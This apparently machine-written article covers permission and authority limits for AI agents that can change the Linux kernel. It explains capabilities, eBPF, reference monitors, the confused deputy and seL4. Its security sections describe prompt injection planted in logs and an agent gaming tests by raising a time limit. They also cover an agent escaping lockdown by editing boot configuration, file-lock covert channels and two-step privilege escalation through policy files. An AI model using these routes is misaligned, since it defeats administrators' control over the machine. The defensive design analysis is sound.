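# Authority and permission boundaries for AI agents that can change the operating system kernel

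## What the kernel controls and how an AI agent reaches it

The kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full hardware privilege and controls memory, processes, files, devices and the network for every other program. AI agents now work on ordinary computers through the same commands that people use, and some of those commands change the kernel. An agent can raise a limit, load a driver, replace the scheduler that divides processor time among programs, or restart the machine into a different kernel. Deciding which of these actions an agent should be able to take, and how to prevent the rest, is mostly an old problem of access control, but it now involves a program whose actions nobody specified in advance. Most of the published work concerns Linux.

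The processor separates the kernel from other programs by running in two modes, called ring 0 and ring 3 on Intel and AMD chips. It executes any instruction in kernel mode (ring 0) but blocks those that remap memory or control a disk in user mode (ring 3). Everything outside the kernel runs in user mode, including browsers, databases and AI agents. A program in user mode can compute on its own memory but needs the kernel for almost anything else.

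A program requests an operation from the kernel through a system call, which the Linux manual's *syscalls* page describes as the fundamental interface between an application and the kernel. The program puts the operation's number and arguments where the kernel reads them, then executes a special instruction that switches the processor to kernel mode at an entry point the kernel set beforehand. Kernel code checks the request, carries it out or refuses it, and returns to the program. Programmers rarely write these steps by hand because library functions handle them.

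"Privileged" also has a second meaning that is easily confused with the hardware one. A process that belongs to root, the administrator's account, still runs in user mode. But on traditional Unix systems it bypasses all the kernel's permission checks, according to the Linux manual's *capabilities(7)* page. A root process cannot access the disk directly, but the kernel will do so at its request.

### From the model's output to the kernel

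A language model by itself only produces text. An agent is a language model that chooses and carries out actions in a loop, together with the software that runs it. The harness is the part of that software that turns the model's output into commands, file changes and network requests.

Suppose a server keeps failing because too many files are open, and a user asks an agent to fix it. Linux keeps the system-wide limit on open files in `/proc/sys/fs/file-max`, which looks like a file but is a window onto a number in the kernel's memory. The model produces a request to run this shell command:

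`echo 500000 > /proc/sys/fs/file-max`

The request alone does not change the machine. The harness reads it, may ask the user to approve it, and starts a shell, normally under the user's own account. The shell treats `>` as an instruction to open the file for writing, and makes a system call to do so before `echo` produces any output. The kernel then checks the shell process's credentials against the file's owner and access rules.

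If the process belongs to root, the kernel returns a file descriptor, a small number that stands for the open file. A second system call writes the text "500000" through that descriptor, and kernel code converts it to a number and stores it as the new limit. If the process belongs to an ordinary account, the kernel refuses to open the file. According to the Linux manual, most failed system calls return a negative error number, which the library wrapper saves for the program to inspect. The shell prints "Permission denied", and the harness returns that text to the model, which may well try another command.

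The request carries the credentials of a process, but no record of whether the idea came from the user, the model, or a web page the model had just read. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the strong claim that whatever the model outputs runs with the full authority of the host user. The title is a metaphor, since an agent's commands run in ring 3 like any other program's. It means that the agent has no internal boundary that would give untrusted text less power than the user's instructions. Approval prompts and sandboxes limit what the agent as a whole can do, but they don't add such a boundary.

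They also tested three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found access checks inside individual tools instead of around the process. The file-editing tool refused a file write that succeeded when the agent used the shell. Both routes end in the same kind of system call to the kernel.

### Permission and authority

Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* distinguishes permission from authority. Permission is what a program may do directly to the objects it can access, while authority is everything it can cause, including through other programs that act on its requests. In the paper's example, Alice has permission to read a file and Bob does not. If Alice sends Bob copies of the text, Bob has authority to read the file, though he never gains permission.

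The open-files limit gives the same result. Suppose the agent runs under an ordinary account that has no permission to write `file-max`, and an administrator installs a service that runs as root and changes kernel settings on request. The agent still cannot write to the file itself. But if the service accepts any setting and any value, the agent has authority over every kernel setting the service can reach. If the service accepts only `file-max` values between 100,000 and 1,000,000, the agent has authority over one number within that range. An auditor who checked only the permissions would find no difference between the two installations.

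Miller and Shapiro conclude from cases like this that someone who looks only at the arrangement of permissions can sometimes rule out a program ever causing some effect, but otherwise can say only that it might. A more precise answer depends on how the programs in between behave. The narrow version of the service is a broker, a trusted program that holds a privilege and performs narrow, checked operations for an agent that does not hold it. The tighter bound on what the agent can cause therefore depends on the broker's code being correct. Miller and Shapiro defined permission and authority informally; *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions.

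An agent can also have authority that nobody meant to give it. If root runs a maintenance script every night and the agent is allowed to edit that script, the agent can do anything root can do, but it has to wait for the next run.

### Three meanings of "capability"

The literature uses the word for three unrelated things, sometimes within a page of each other.

Linux divides the power of root into separate flags called capabilities. These flags are coarse. For example, `CAP_CHOWN` lets a process change the ownership of any file on the system, and there is no flag for changing the ownership of one particular file. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) argues from this that a fixed set of flags cannot on its own give each program only what its task needs, because the files and programs on a system keep changing.

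An object capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and carries the right to use it. Miller and Shapiro illustrate the idea with two ways to copy a file in a shell. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, `cp` receives two names and opens the files itself, so it must have the user's power over any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the shell opens both files and passes two descriptors to `cat`, which still runs with all the user's power but needs only the descriptors for this task. Miller and colleagues call Unix file descriptors nearly equivalent to object capabilities. The difference is that an access list governs the channel processes use to pass descriptors to each other, so containing a descriptor depends on that list.

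The last meaning is what a model is able to do. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Agentic OS*, gave the coding agent Claude Code full permissions and asked it to write a simple Linux scheduler. One of three attempts worked, though that figure is probably out of date. The test measured the model's skill, which doesn't affect what the kernel would allow, so a weak model with root access can do more damage than a strong one without it.

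### Operations that change kernel state

Kernel state is everything the kernel holds that shapes how the machine behaves. These are the main ways to change it on Linux.

| Operation | What it does | Usual route |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime settings | Change a value that the running kernel consults, such as the limit on open files | Write to a file under `/proc/sys` |
| Kernel modules | Load compiled code, often a driver, into the kernel and run it there | `init_module`, `finit_module` |
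| eBPF programs | Attach a small program to a point inside the kernel after an automatic check | `bpf` |
| Mounts and namespaces | Attach a file system to the directory tree; give some processes their own view of files, process numbers or the network | `mount`, `unshare`, `setns` |
| Resource limits | Cap what a process may use, such as open files or child processes | `setrlimit` |
| Scheduling policy | Determine which processes run first, and on which processor cores | `sched_setscheduler`, `sched_setaffinity` |
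| Security policy | Change the rules by which the kernel refuses or records operations | Audit rules, security-module configuration |
| Boot configuration | Set options that take effect at the next start, including which security modules run | Kernel command line |
| Reboot | Restart the machine, or load another kernel to run in place of the present one | `reboot`, `kexec_load` |

Some of these operations only adjust values that existing kernel code uses, but they can still do harm. *Documentation for /proc/sys/kernel/* (van Riel and Shen, 1998) advises administrators to read both the documentation and the source code before changing any of these files, because some can wreck a system. An agent that set `file-max` far too low would stop most programs from opening anything. Still, a setting can only select among behaviours that kernel developers anticipated, and most settings return to their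 configured values at the next restart.

According to the Linux manual's *init_module, finit_module* page, the system call that loads a kernel module copies it into kernel space and then runs the module's own start-up function. From then on, the module's instructions execute with full hardware privilege. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (Gbadamosi, Leonardi et al., 2024) notes that administrators use modules when settings cannot express the policy they want, and that any bug they miss could easily crash the machine.

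Whether a change requires privilege can also depend on its direction. A process may lower its own resource limits or priority without special privilege, but it generally needs privilege to raise a hard limit or its priority.

### eBPF and its verifier

eBPF offers a middle course between settings and modules: it runs small programs inside the Linux kernel after a built-in verifier has checked them. It matters for agents because it lets them supply new kernel behaviour, including whole schedulers, without the free hand that a module has.

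A developer or a model writes the program in a language such as C, and a compiler translates it into eBPF's instruction set. A loader submits the result through the `bpf` system call. If the verifier accepts the program, the kernel returns a file descriptor, usually after translating the program into native machine instructions. The loader uses that descriptor to attach the program to a hook, a point in the kernel's execution such as the arrival of a network packet or the start of a system call. The program then runs whenever execution reaches the hook. The kernel lets a process pin eBPF objects in a special file system, so an agent's eBPF program may keep running after the agent has exited.

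The verifier never runs the program on real data. It first examines the possible routes through the instructions and rejects programs with unreachable code. Then it simulates every feasible path, one instruction at a time, and tracks for each register whether it holds a number or a pointer, what range the number can take, and which memory the pointer may reach. Two of the properties it checks matter most:

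- **Memory safety.** The program must not read or write outside the memory it may use, or use memory after releasing it. A program that inspects network packets, for example, has to compare its position with the end of the packet before it reads a header. If it leaves out the comparison, the verifier cannot rule out a read past the end, and rejects it.
- **Termination.** The program must finish. The verifier explores a limited number of instructions across all paths, and rejects any program that it cannot show to end within that budget. The Linux kernel documentation's *eBPF verifier* page describes the check as disallowing loops altogether. Gbadamosi and colleagues, who describe Linux 6.7, report a looser rule under which only loops that the verifier cannot show to end are out.

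It also checks that the program releases its locks and memory, does not expose kernel addresses to ordinary programs, and never holds two locks at once.

The verifier's checks do not establish whether a program is a good idea. Gbadamosi and colleagues explain eBPF with a few lines of C that discard every incoming UDP packet sent over IPv4. The verifier correctly accepts this program because it is memory-safe and it ends. Most lookups of internet names use UDP, so running the program on the wrong server would cause an outage. In scheduling, the standard verifier does not detect starvation (a process never getting its turn) or unfairness, so Zheng and colleagues added their own analysis for both.

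### How an agent can go wrong, and why limits are hard to place

An agent can cause harm by mistake, without an adversary. When Zheng and colleagues tested the unassisted coding agent, they observed that it needed root access, could crash the system during testing, and had no fallback if its scheduler failed. They then built a broker that tests schedulers in a separate virtual machine before deployment, so that the agent does not need root access.

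Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that leads a model to follow instructions its user did not give. An agent diagnosing a slow server reads its logs, and outsiders can often influence what those logs contain. According to Li and colleagues, agents are vulnerable because one model receives the system prompt, user request, tool output and file contents, and cannot reliably tell them apart. When an injection succeeds, the attacker selects the command, so the agent's mistakes are no longer random.

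An agent may also have aims that its user does not share. Training that rewards passing tests could produce an agent that raises a time limit to get a passing result. Such an agent may itself look for gaps in its limits, over many steps. Li and colleagues observe that agent products treat the model as a cooperative component, while operating systems assume that a running program may be hostile. Zheng and colleagues make an assumption between these two. They design for an agent that may be incautious, which is a weaker assumption than that the agent works against its limits.

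The kernel can enforce limits less reliably on a program that is allowed to change the kernel than on most software, because the program may be able to change the mechanism that limits it. A kernel module runs at the same hardware privilege as the code that checks permissions, and can overwrite that code. Some Linux capabilities allow less drastic operations with similar effects, letting a process change the audit rules that would record its actions or suspend the system-call filter on another process that it is tracing.

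Linux's lockdown feature tries to protect the running kernel even from root, and the Linux manual's *kernel_lockdown(7)* page shows how many routes it has to close. Under lockdown, the kernel accepts only modules and replacement kernels with a valid signature or an equivalent integrity check, and blocks the special files that expose its memory. It also restricts direct configuration of devices, because a device can write to memory, and forbids unencrypted hibernation, because that leaves a copy of the kernel on a disk where another program could access it. Lockdown depends on the boot configuration. If the kernel command line lists security modules, lockdown must be among them. Secure Boot, a firmware check, turns lockdown on automatically. On a machine without it, an agent allowed to edit the boot configuration and restart the machine could probably disable lockdown by doing so.

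## Theory: why the limit must lie outside the program it limits

Security researchers were studying programs that could remove their own limits about fifty years ago. Anderson (1972) wrote *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* for a panel that advised the US Air Force on computers shared by people with different security clearances. Earlier defences kept outsiders away from the machine, but the panel assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account who could write programs to change the operating system's own controls.

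Testing could not settle whether a system would withstand such a user, because a failed attempt to break in would show only that one team had found no way in. Teams of specialists had tried to break into several systems, and every attempt that Anderson knew of had succeeded.

### The reference monitor

The panel favoured a design called a reference monitor. It compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it:

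1. It must be tamper-proof.
2. Every access must go through it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The monitor must be small enough to examine completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it resists tampering and catches every access. Anderson also considered a monitor that suspends its checks for some programs. Those programs then become part of the security apparatus, so they must also be tamper-proof and small enough to verify. By this reasoning, an agent that can load a kernel module is part of the kernel's security apparatus. Nobody can yet analyse a large language model completely, so the agent does not meet the verification requirement, however well it behaves in tests.

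Anderson applied the requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own region of memory. But a program that needed input or output called the supervisor, the part of the system that ran with full privilege, and the hardware suspended its memory check while most of the supervisor ran, so some accesses went unchecked. The supervisor did not itself qualify as the monitor because, with its supporting software, it came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify. The Linux kernel runs to millions of lines and fails the size requirement by a wider margin. Its checks still stop a great deal, but nobody can claim that they provide the assurance Anderson wanted.

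Instructions in a prompt meet none of the three requirements, as Li and colleagues point out. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) traces this weakness to the fact that only the model applies such instructions, so later text can override them. The paper examines four agents in the style of OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that users extend with third-party add-ons. All four checked file access at the same privilege level at which they processed untrusted input.

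A reference monitor also depends on conditions outside it. Anderson's design assumes working hardware, physical security and reliable identification of every user. Agents weaken the last assumption, because the user's account does not show who chose the action.

### Principles for placing limits

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, listed eight design principles because nobody knew how to build a system without flaws. Under their principle of least privilege, every program and user should work with only the privileges the job requires. This limits the damage from an error and shortens an investigation, because fewer programs could have misused any given privilege. An agent that has to raise the limit on open files needs permission to change only that number, but root access gives it control of the whole machine.

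A second principle, fail-safe defaults, is to refuse access unless a rule allows it. Saltzer and Schroeder argued that this makes mistakes easier to notice. If a list of allowed operations leaves out something necessary, a legitimate request fails and somebody complains. But a dangerous operation missing from a list of forbidden ones will succeed, and the mistake may go unnoticed. For example, a harness might block the command `insmod` but overlook `modprobe`, which also loads kernel modules.

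Complete mediation requires a check on every access, including those during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, so a change to the boot configuration needs the same scrutiny as a change to the running kernel. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save the result of an earlier check, because the user's rights may have changed since then. An "always allow" answer to an agent's approval prompt is a saved result of this kind.

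Under separation of privilege, an operation needs two keys held by different parties, as with a bank's safe-deposit box. An administrator could require both the agent's request and a person's approval before the machine starts a different kernel. This fails if the agent can also give the approval.

Saltzer and Schroeder described the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. They also distinguished protection from features that only prevent mistakes, and thought it wrong to claim any security for a system that had only such features. If an agent can avoid a confirmation prompt by running the risky command from a script, the prompt only prevents mistakes. It may still be worth having for an agent that is merely careless.

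Some designers proposed recording violations instead of preventing them. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that this would work on computers, because a clever attacker can undo the damage and alter the record. An audit log is therefore good evidence of an agent's actions only if the agent cannot change the log.

### The access matrix

A list of a program's current permissions does not show what the program could do later. In Saltzer and Schroeder's example, an auditor who wants to know whether a user called O'Hara could ever read file X must check whether O'Hara has access now, then whether he may change the rules for X, then whether he may change who is allowed to change those rules, and so on.

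Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, gave this problem a mathematical form. A protection system at any moment consists of a set *S* of subjects, such as processes, a set *O* of objects, such as files, and a matrix *P*. The entry *P*[*s*, *o*] is the set of rights that subject *s* has over object *o*. Every subject is also an object, because one process can hold rights over another. The model also allows a file to have a row of its own, which is useful for a policy file. Here is a small example:

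| | Policy file | Kernel settings |
|---|---|---|
| **Administrator** | read | own, read, write |
| **Agent** | own, read | read |
| **Policy file** | – | governs |

The matrix changes only through a fixed list of commands. Each command tests whether certain rights are present. If they are, it performs one or more primitive operations: enter or delete a right, create or destroy a subject, create or destroy an object. Suppose that the system has these two commands:

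- **CONFER(*x*, *y*, *f*):** if *x* owns *f*, enter "write" into *P*[*y*, *f*].
- **EDIT(*x*, *p*, *f*):** if *x* can write *p*, and *p* governs *f*, enter "write" into *P*[*x*, *f*].

CONFER comes from the paper and lets an owner give rights to anyone, including itself. EDIT was added for this example and represents a policy file whose contents determine who can write the settings.

The agent begins without write access to the policy file or the kernel settings, but the rules allow it to gain both in two steps. It first runs CONFER(agent, agent, policy file), which succeeds because the agent owns the policy file. It then runs EDIT(agent, policy file, kernel settings) and gains write access to the kernel settings.

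### When nobody can compute whether a right will leak

Harrison and colleagues asked whether an algorithm could determine, for any list of commands and any starting matrix, if some sequence of those commands can enter a particular right into a cell that lacked it. They proved that this problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly in every case.

*The Harrison-Rizzo-Ullman result* (Rothstein, 2005) describes how the proof makes a protection system emulate a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer. Subjects stand for the cells of the machine's memory tape, and rights stand for the symbols on it. Each step of the machine becomes a command that tests some rights and replaces them with others. When the machine needs more tape, a command creates another subject. One special right enters the matrix only if the machine halts. An algorithm that could always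 predict whether this right will leak could therefore predict whether any computer program will halt, and Alan Turing had already shown that no algorithm can do that.

If no command could create anything, the matrix could take only finitely many forms, and a program could in principle check them all. Agents constantly create files and processes, so that limit does not apply to them.

Harrison and colleagues also found that the question is decidable if each command performs only one primitive operation. CONFER and EDIT both meet this restriction. Their command for creating a file does not, because it also makes the creator the file's owner, and they concede that the restricted class is not very realistic. Even in this class the problem is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take exponential time in the worst case. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman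 Revisited*, later found and repaired an error in the NP-completeness proof, which did not affect the undecidability theorem.

The question is also decidable for some more useful classes of system. The textbook chapter *Foundational Results* describes a system by Jones, Lipton and Snyder, also from 1976, in which an algorithm can answer it in time proportional to the size of the system. In *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, Li and Tripunitara dispute the common belief that the question is undecidable whenever owners can grant access to others. They give an algorithm for a well-known scheme of that type, by Graham and Denning, and its running time grows with the cube of the input size.

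The theorem gives designers a reason to choose rules simple enough to analyse. It doesn't show that every system is unsafe, or that nobody can analyse a particular one. Tripunitara and Li describe a small system with one user, Alice, in which the only command that grants "read" requires the giver to have it already. Nobody has it at the start, so nobody can ever acquire it. The argument takes a few lines, however many files Alice creates.

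An agent that can grant rights or edit policy makes the analysis harder in two ways. It can carry out long sequences of permitted changes, and might well find one that the administrator missed. It may also be able to change the commands themselves, which the theorem and the algorithms all treat as fixed. An agent that rewrites a broker or loads a kernel module replaces the list of commands, so any analysis of the old list no longer applies. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw-style agents can install new skills or modify their own code, so this is already a practical possibility.

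The remedy is to give the agent no rights over the policy and no command that could grant it any. Linux applies the same principle in its one-way restrictions, which a process can place on itself but never lift.

### The confused deputy

A program can also misuse its permissions without gaining any new ones. In *The Confused Deputy*, Hardy (1988) tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

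The compiler was in a directory called SYSX. A user who ran it could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics for the company on how people used the programming language, and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. Users had no permission to write in that directory, so the company gave the compiler itself a licence to write to any file there.

SYSX also contained BILL, the company's billing records. One user learned the name and gave BILL to the compiler as the file for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX. The compiler then wrote the debugging output over the billing records.

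Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The part of the compiler that wrote debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler the licence. A check for the name BILL would have missed the other sensitive files in SYSX. A ban on the whole directory would have blocked users with a legitimate reason to write there. The problem arose because the compiler had permissions from both the user and the company but no way to specify which to use when it opened a file.

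Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose which of its two sources of authority to use. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the company had other kinds of permission besides file access. When Hardy last wrote out the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

He preferred to have the compiler hold an object capability for STAT and the user pass it another for the debugging output. The compiler would then write to each file through the capability provided for it. A user without a capability for BILL could not have passed one to the compiler. A University of Texas lecture, also called *The Confused Deputy*, shows the same solution on Unix. A launcher opens the debugging file and passes the compiler a file descriptor.

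A broker for an AI agent can fail the same way the compiler did. Suppose a broker runs as root and saves a report to whatever path the agent supplies. If the agent, or an attacker who has misled it, supplies the path of a security configuration file, the broker overwrites the file. If the agent instead has to open the report file itself and pass the broker a file descriptor, the kernel checks the agent's permissions rather than the broker's, and the attack fails.

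Capabilities help less when the agent is the deputy. A malicious web page can cause the agent to misuse a right to the kernel settings that it already has, even though the page cannot give it that right. In Hardy's compiler, fixed code matched each output to its reference, whereas a language model makes that choice each time from text that may include the attacker's. The capabilities an agent holds while it reads untrusted text therefore limit what a successful injection can do directly.

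### Object capabilities and attenuation

Hardy's solution uses capabilities, an older idea that Habitat Chronicles (2017) traces to a 1966 paper by Dennis and Van Horn. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a capability as a ticket that the system accepts without looking up the holder in a list.

A holder can also pass on less authority than it has, which is called attenuation. A program that can read and write a file might give another program a capability that only allows reading. The broker for the open-files limit attenuates more finely by giving the agent a reference to a single operation. The agent could then give a sub-agent a reference that only reports the current value, and at each step the recipient would get no more authority than the giver had.

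Current agents don't generally work this way. In the tests by Li and colleagues, sub-agents inherited their parent's permissions. A sub-agent assigned to summarise a log could therefore do everything its parent could, and an attacker who injected instructions into the log would gain the same permissions.

Several operating systems have used object capabilities. KeyKOS, which Hardy's company developed, used them to implement directories and other ordinary facilities. Hardy reports that capability systems were usually smaller than equivalent systems with access lists because one mechanism replaced many, though he is a developer describing his own product. EROS, a later research system, continued KeyKOS's design.

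Capsicum instead added capabilities to FreeBSD, a Unix system. A process in capability mode can't open files by their global names. It has to use the descriptors it holds, and each descriptor's rights can be restricted. Hardy had warned that systems that mix capabilities with traditional mechanisms sometimes get the disadvantages of both. Capsicum partly avoids this problem by removing the traditional way of opening files in capability mode.

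### Confinement and harmful combinations

Capabilities restrict which objects a program can reach, but not what it does with information it already has. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to a service written by someone else. The service needs the data to do its job but must not pass it to the service's owner.

Lampson listed ways a service might leak data. The service could write the data to a file that the service's owner can read, send the owner a message, or encode the data in its bill. A subtler method uses file locks. If the system lets only one program at a time open a certain file, the service can open it to signal a one and close it to signal a zero. An accomplice reads the signal by trying to open the same file, which fails if the service has it open. With two more files as clocks, the pair can send a stream of data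 without writing anything to a file. The service could also vary its use of the processor and disk, so that another program on the machine could read the message from changes in speed.

Total isolation would prevent all this, but a program that cannot call the operating system is of little use. Lampson therefore proposed a rule of transitivity, under which whatever a confined program calls must be either confined or trusted. The rule applies to an agent's tools and sub-agents. The supervisor (in current terms, the kernel) cannot be confined, so the customer has to trust it.

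Even a kernel that works as intended cannot easily block signals that a program sends through timing or system load. Lampson suggested that the kernel could hide these signals by slowing the program down or adding meaningless disk operations, or could just limit how much data escapes. He doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every such channel in even a moderately complex system.

An agent can often do harm without a hidden channel, by combining operations that it is allowed to perform. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that may read an internal service, summarise the result with a model and write a report. Each operation is permitted, but together they can carry confidential data out of the organisation. Changes to kernel settings can combine in similar ways. Suppose that a broker offers one operation that turns off swap space, the disk area that the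 kernel uses when memory runs short, and another that raises a service's memory limit. Either may be harmless alone, but an agent that uses both could bring down the server.

Zhao and colleagues propose labeling data by its source and checking the labels wherever information leaves. Labels address leaks, but they would not detect the memory problem because it involves no secret. A broker could prevent that problem by checking each request against the machine's current state, but only if someone has thought of the combination beforehand.

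### Tasks that nobody can specify beforehand

Least privilege depends on somebody knowing what the job requires. That is realistic for a compiler, but an agent asked to find out why a server is slow may need to read logs, measure the disk, change a scheduling setting or do something that nobody listed. An administrator who grants only what seems certain to be necessary will often leave the agent stuck, while granting everything that might be useful gives it close to root access.

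The usual reply is to grant rights at the moment of delegation. In Hardy's example, the compiler's developers could not know which debugging file a future user would choose. With capabilities they did not need to, because each user would supply the right to one file along with the request. Similarly, a person who asks an agent to fix the open-files error could hand over the right to change that limit for the length of the task. Zhao and colleagues build this idea into an operating-system design. The agent declares its task before it starts, and the system creates only the interfaces listed in the declaration.

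This reply works best when the request itself shows which rights are necessary. But a diagnosis often changes direction halfway. If the agent finds that the open-files error was a symptom of a faulty driver, it has to ask for the right to unload a kernel module. If a person decides whether to grant it, the protection depends on how attentive that person still is after many similar requests. If the decision is based on the agent's own account of its task, the limit has moved back inside the program. AgenticOS does not resolve this difficulty. Its security analysis assumes that the declarations come from a trusted source, although the agent submits them.

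Delegation still reduces the problem. An agent that must request each kernel operation can do less harm between requests than one that has held root since it started, and the requests leave a record. Delegation seems best suited to kernel changes that are rare and easy to describe, such as loading one named module. It is weaker for an agent that adjusts many settings every minute. For that agent, a fixed range for each setting is probably more practical than repeated approval.

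### seL4's proof and the choice of policy

seL4 is a small kernel built on object capabilities, and the best-known attempt to satisfy Anderson's size requirement in full. Its developers published a machine-checked proof in 2009 that its C code, roughly ten thousand lines, does only what a formal specification allows. Some common errors, such as a write past the end of a buffer, therefore cannot occur in the verified code. Later proofs established that the specification enforces the limits that capabilities express, so that a program cannot alter memory that its capabilities give it no way to write.

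The original proof assumed that the compiler, the start-up code, some hand-written assembly code and the hardware all worked correctly. Later work removed the assumption about the compiler for certain processors. The proofs apply only to particular configurations of the kernel, and they do not cover timing channels such as Lampson's signals through changes in speed.

The seL4 proofs also take the distribution of capabilities as given. If an administrator gives an agent a capability for the wrong device, seL4 will enforce that arrangement. The proofs also don't cover the programs that run on top of the kernel, so a poorly written broker on seL4 would still accept a ruinous setting.

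Lampson reached a similar limit from the customer's side. Apart from leaking data, a service may fail to do what its owner promised, and he knew of no general technical solution to that short of certifying the program. He noted that bad results at least leave evidence, while a leak usually leaves none. An agent's poor scheduler would noticeably slow the machine, though perhaps only after it had done some damage.

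For the same reason, a proof about the broker that sets the limit on open files could show only that no request, from the agent or from anyone who has misled it, will set a value outside the permitted range. It could not show that the lowest permitted value is enough for a particular server. That depends on the programs the server runs, which an administrator has to measure.

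## Kernel rules: what each Linux capability lets a process change

Since version 2.2, Linux has divided root's power into capabilities, which are flags that a process can hold. The current Linux manual lists 41 of them, and none is narrow enough to grant only the right to set one number within a range. Whether an agent can load a module or change a network route depends mostly on which capabilities its process holds and on what happens to them when that process starts another program. Agents do this constantly, because most shell commands are separate programs.

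### Five sets for each process

The kernel keeps five sets of capabilities for every thread of a process. In most programs all the threads have the same ones.

- Effective: the flags that the kernel consults when it checks an operation.
- Permitted: the flags that the process may switch on in its effective set.
- Inheritable: the flags that can pass to a new program if that program's file also lists them.
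- Bounding: a ceiling on the flags that a new program's file can grant.
- Ambient: the flags that pass to any ordinary program the process starts. A flag can be ambient only while it is also permitted and inheritable.

A careful program leaves a flag in its permitted set and switches it on only when needed, so that a bug elsewhere does less harm. This does little to restrain an agent, because an attacker who can choose the agent's actions can make it switch the flag on first. Dropping the flag from the permitted set is more effective, because the process can then get it back only by running a program that grants it.

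Running a program can grant capabilities to a process because executable files can have capabilities too. Since Linux 2.6.24, an administrator has been able to attach a permitted set, an inheritable set and a single effective bit to an executable file.

### The rule for starting a program

A shell starts most commands in two steps. The `fork` call copies the shell's process, including its capability sets, and `execve` then replaces the program in the copy. At the second step the kernel works out a new permitted set:

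P′(permitted) = (P(inheritable) ∩ F(inheritable)) ∪ (F(permitted) ∩ P(bounding)) ∪ P′(ambient)

P is one of the process's sets before the call, P′ is the same set afterwards, and F is one of the file's sets. ∩ keeps only the flags that two sets share, and ∪ combines two sets. A flag reaches the new program if the process can pass it on and the file accepts it, if the file grants it and the bounding set allows it, or if it is ambient. The kernel empties the ambient set first if the file has capabilities of its own or is set to run under its owner's or group's identity.

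Suppose an agent under an ordinary account starts a network tool with these sets in force:

- P(inheritable) = {`CAP_SYS_NICE`}
- P(bounding) = {`CAP_NET_ADMIN`, `CAP_SYS_NICE`}
- P(ambient) = ∅, the empty set
- F(inheritable) = {`CAP_SYS_NICE`}
- F(permitted) = {`CAP_NET_ADMIN`, `CAP_SYS_MODULE`}

`CAP_SYS_NICE` covers process priorities, `CAP_NET_ADMIN` covers network configuration and `CAP_SYS_MODULE` covers kernel modules. The first part of the rule gives `CAP_SYS_NICE`, because both inheritable sets contain it. The second part gives only `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, because the bounding set lacks `CAP_SYS_MODULE`, and the third part gives nothing. The tool therefore starts with `CAP_SYS_NICE` and `CAP_NET_ADMIN` in its permitted set and cannot load a kernel module, even though its file lists `CAP_SYS_MODULE`.

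If the file's effective bit is off, the tool starts with an empty effective set and has to switch on the flags it needs. If the bit is on, the kernel would normally switch on every permitted flag, but in this case it refuses to start the tool. The bit marks a program that cannot manage its own capabilities, and such a program might behave dangerously with only some of the capabilities it was written to use.

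If the tool now starts a shell, the shell gets no capabilities, because its file has none and the ambient set is empty. A harness can therefore hold `CAP_NET_ADMIN` without passing it to the commands that the model writes, as long as the harness doesn't run as root and keeps the capability out of the ambient set. This protection applies only to separate programs, because a tool built into the harness runs in the harness's process and has the same capabilities.

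When a process with user ID 0 (root) starts a program, the kernel instead acts as if the file listed every capability, and the rule simplifies to P′(permitted) = P(inheritable) ∪ P(bounding). All the permitted capabilities are active as soon as the program starts. The first process on the machine has a full bounding set and its descendants inherit it, so every command that an agent runs as root normally gets every capability.

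### Reach, duration and reversal

A container is a group of processes that container software has given their own namespaces for mounts, networking, process numbers and so on. The kernel has no single object that represents it. A change stays inside a container only if the kernel keeps the changed resource separate for each namespace. For example, each network namespace has its own routing tables, but the whole machine shares one system clock. Most of the gates below come from the Linux manual's list of capabilities.

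| Operation | Capability or other gate | Reach | Survives a reboot? | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a memory setting such as `vm.swappiness` | User ID 0 on the host | Whole machine | No, unless a start-up file repeats it | Write the old value back |
| Change firewall rules, routes or interfaces | `CAP_NET_ADMIN` | One container if it has its own network namespace, otherwise the whole machine | No, unless a start-up file repeats it | Restore the old configuration |
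| Load a kernel module | `CAP_SYS_MODULE` | Whole machine | No, unless a start-up file lists it | Unload it, or restart if it will not unload or has damaged the kernel |
| Load and attach an eBPF program | `CAP_BPF`, often with `CAP_PERFMON` or `CAP_NET_ADMIN` | Depends on the hook; often the whole machine | No, unless a service reloads it | Detach it and remove any pins |
| Mount a file system | `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | One container if it has its own mount namespace, otherwise the whole machine | No, unless a start-up file lists it | Unmount it |
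| Turn off swap space | `CAP_SYS_ADMIN` | Whole machine | No, unless a start-up file changes too | Turn it on again |
| Raise a hard resource limit | `CAP_SYS_RESOURCE` | One process and the children it starts afterwards | No | Lower the limit |
| Give a process real-time priority | `CAP_SYS_NICE` | One process, though it can starve the others | No | Restore the old policy |
| Read or alter the memory of another user's process | `CAP_SYS_PTRACE` | One process at a time | No | Restart the process; nothing recalls data already read |
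| Change audit rules | `CAP_AUDIT_CONTROL` | Whole machine | No, unless a start-up file repeats it | Restore the rules; missed records stay missing |
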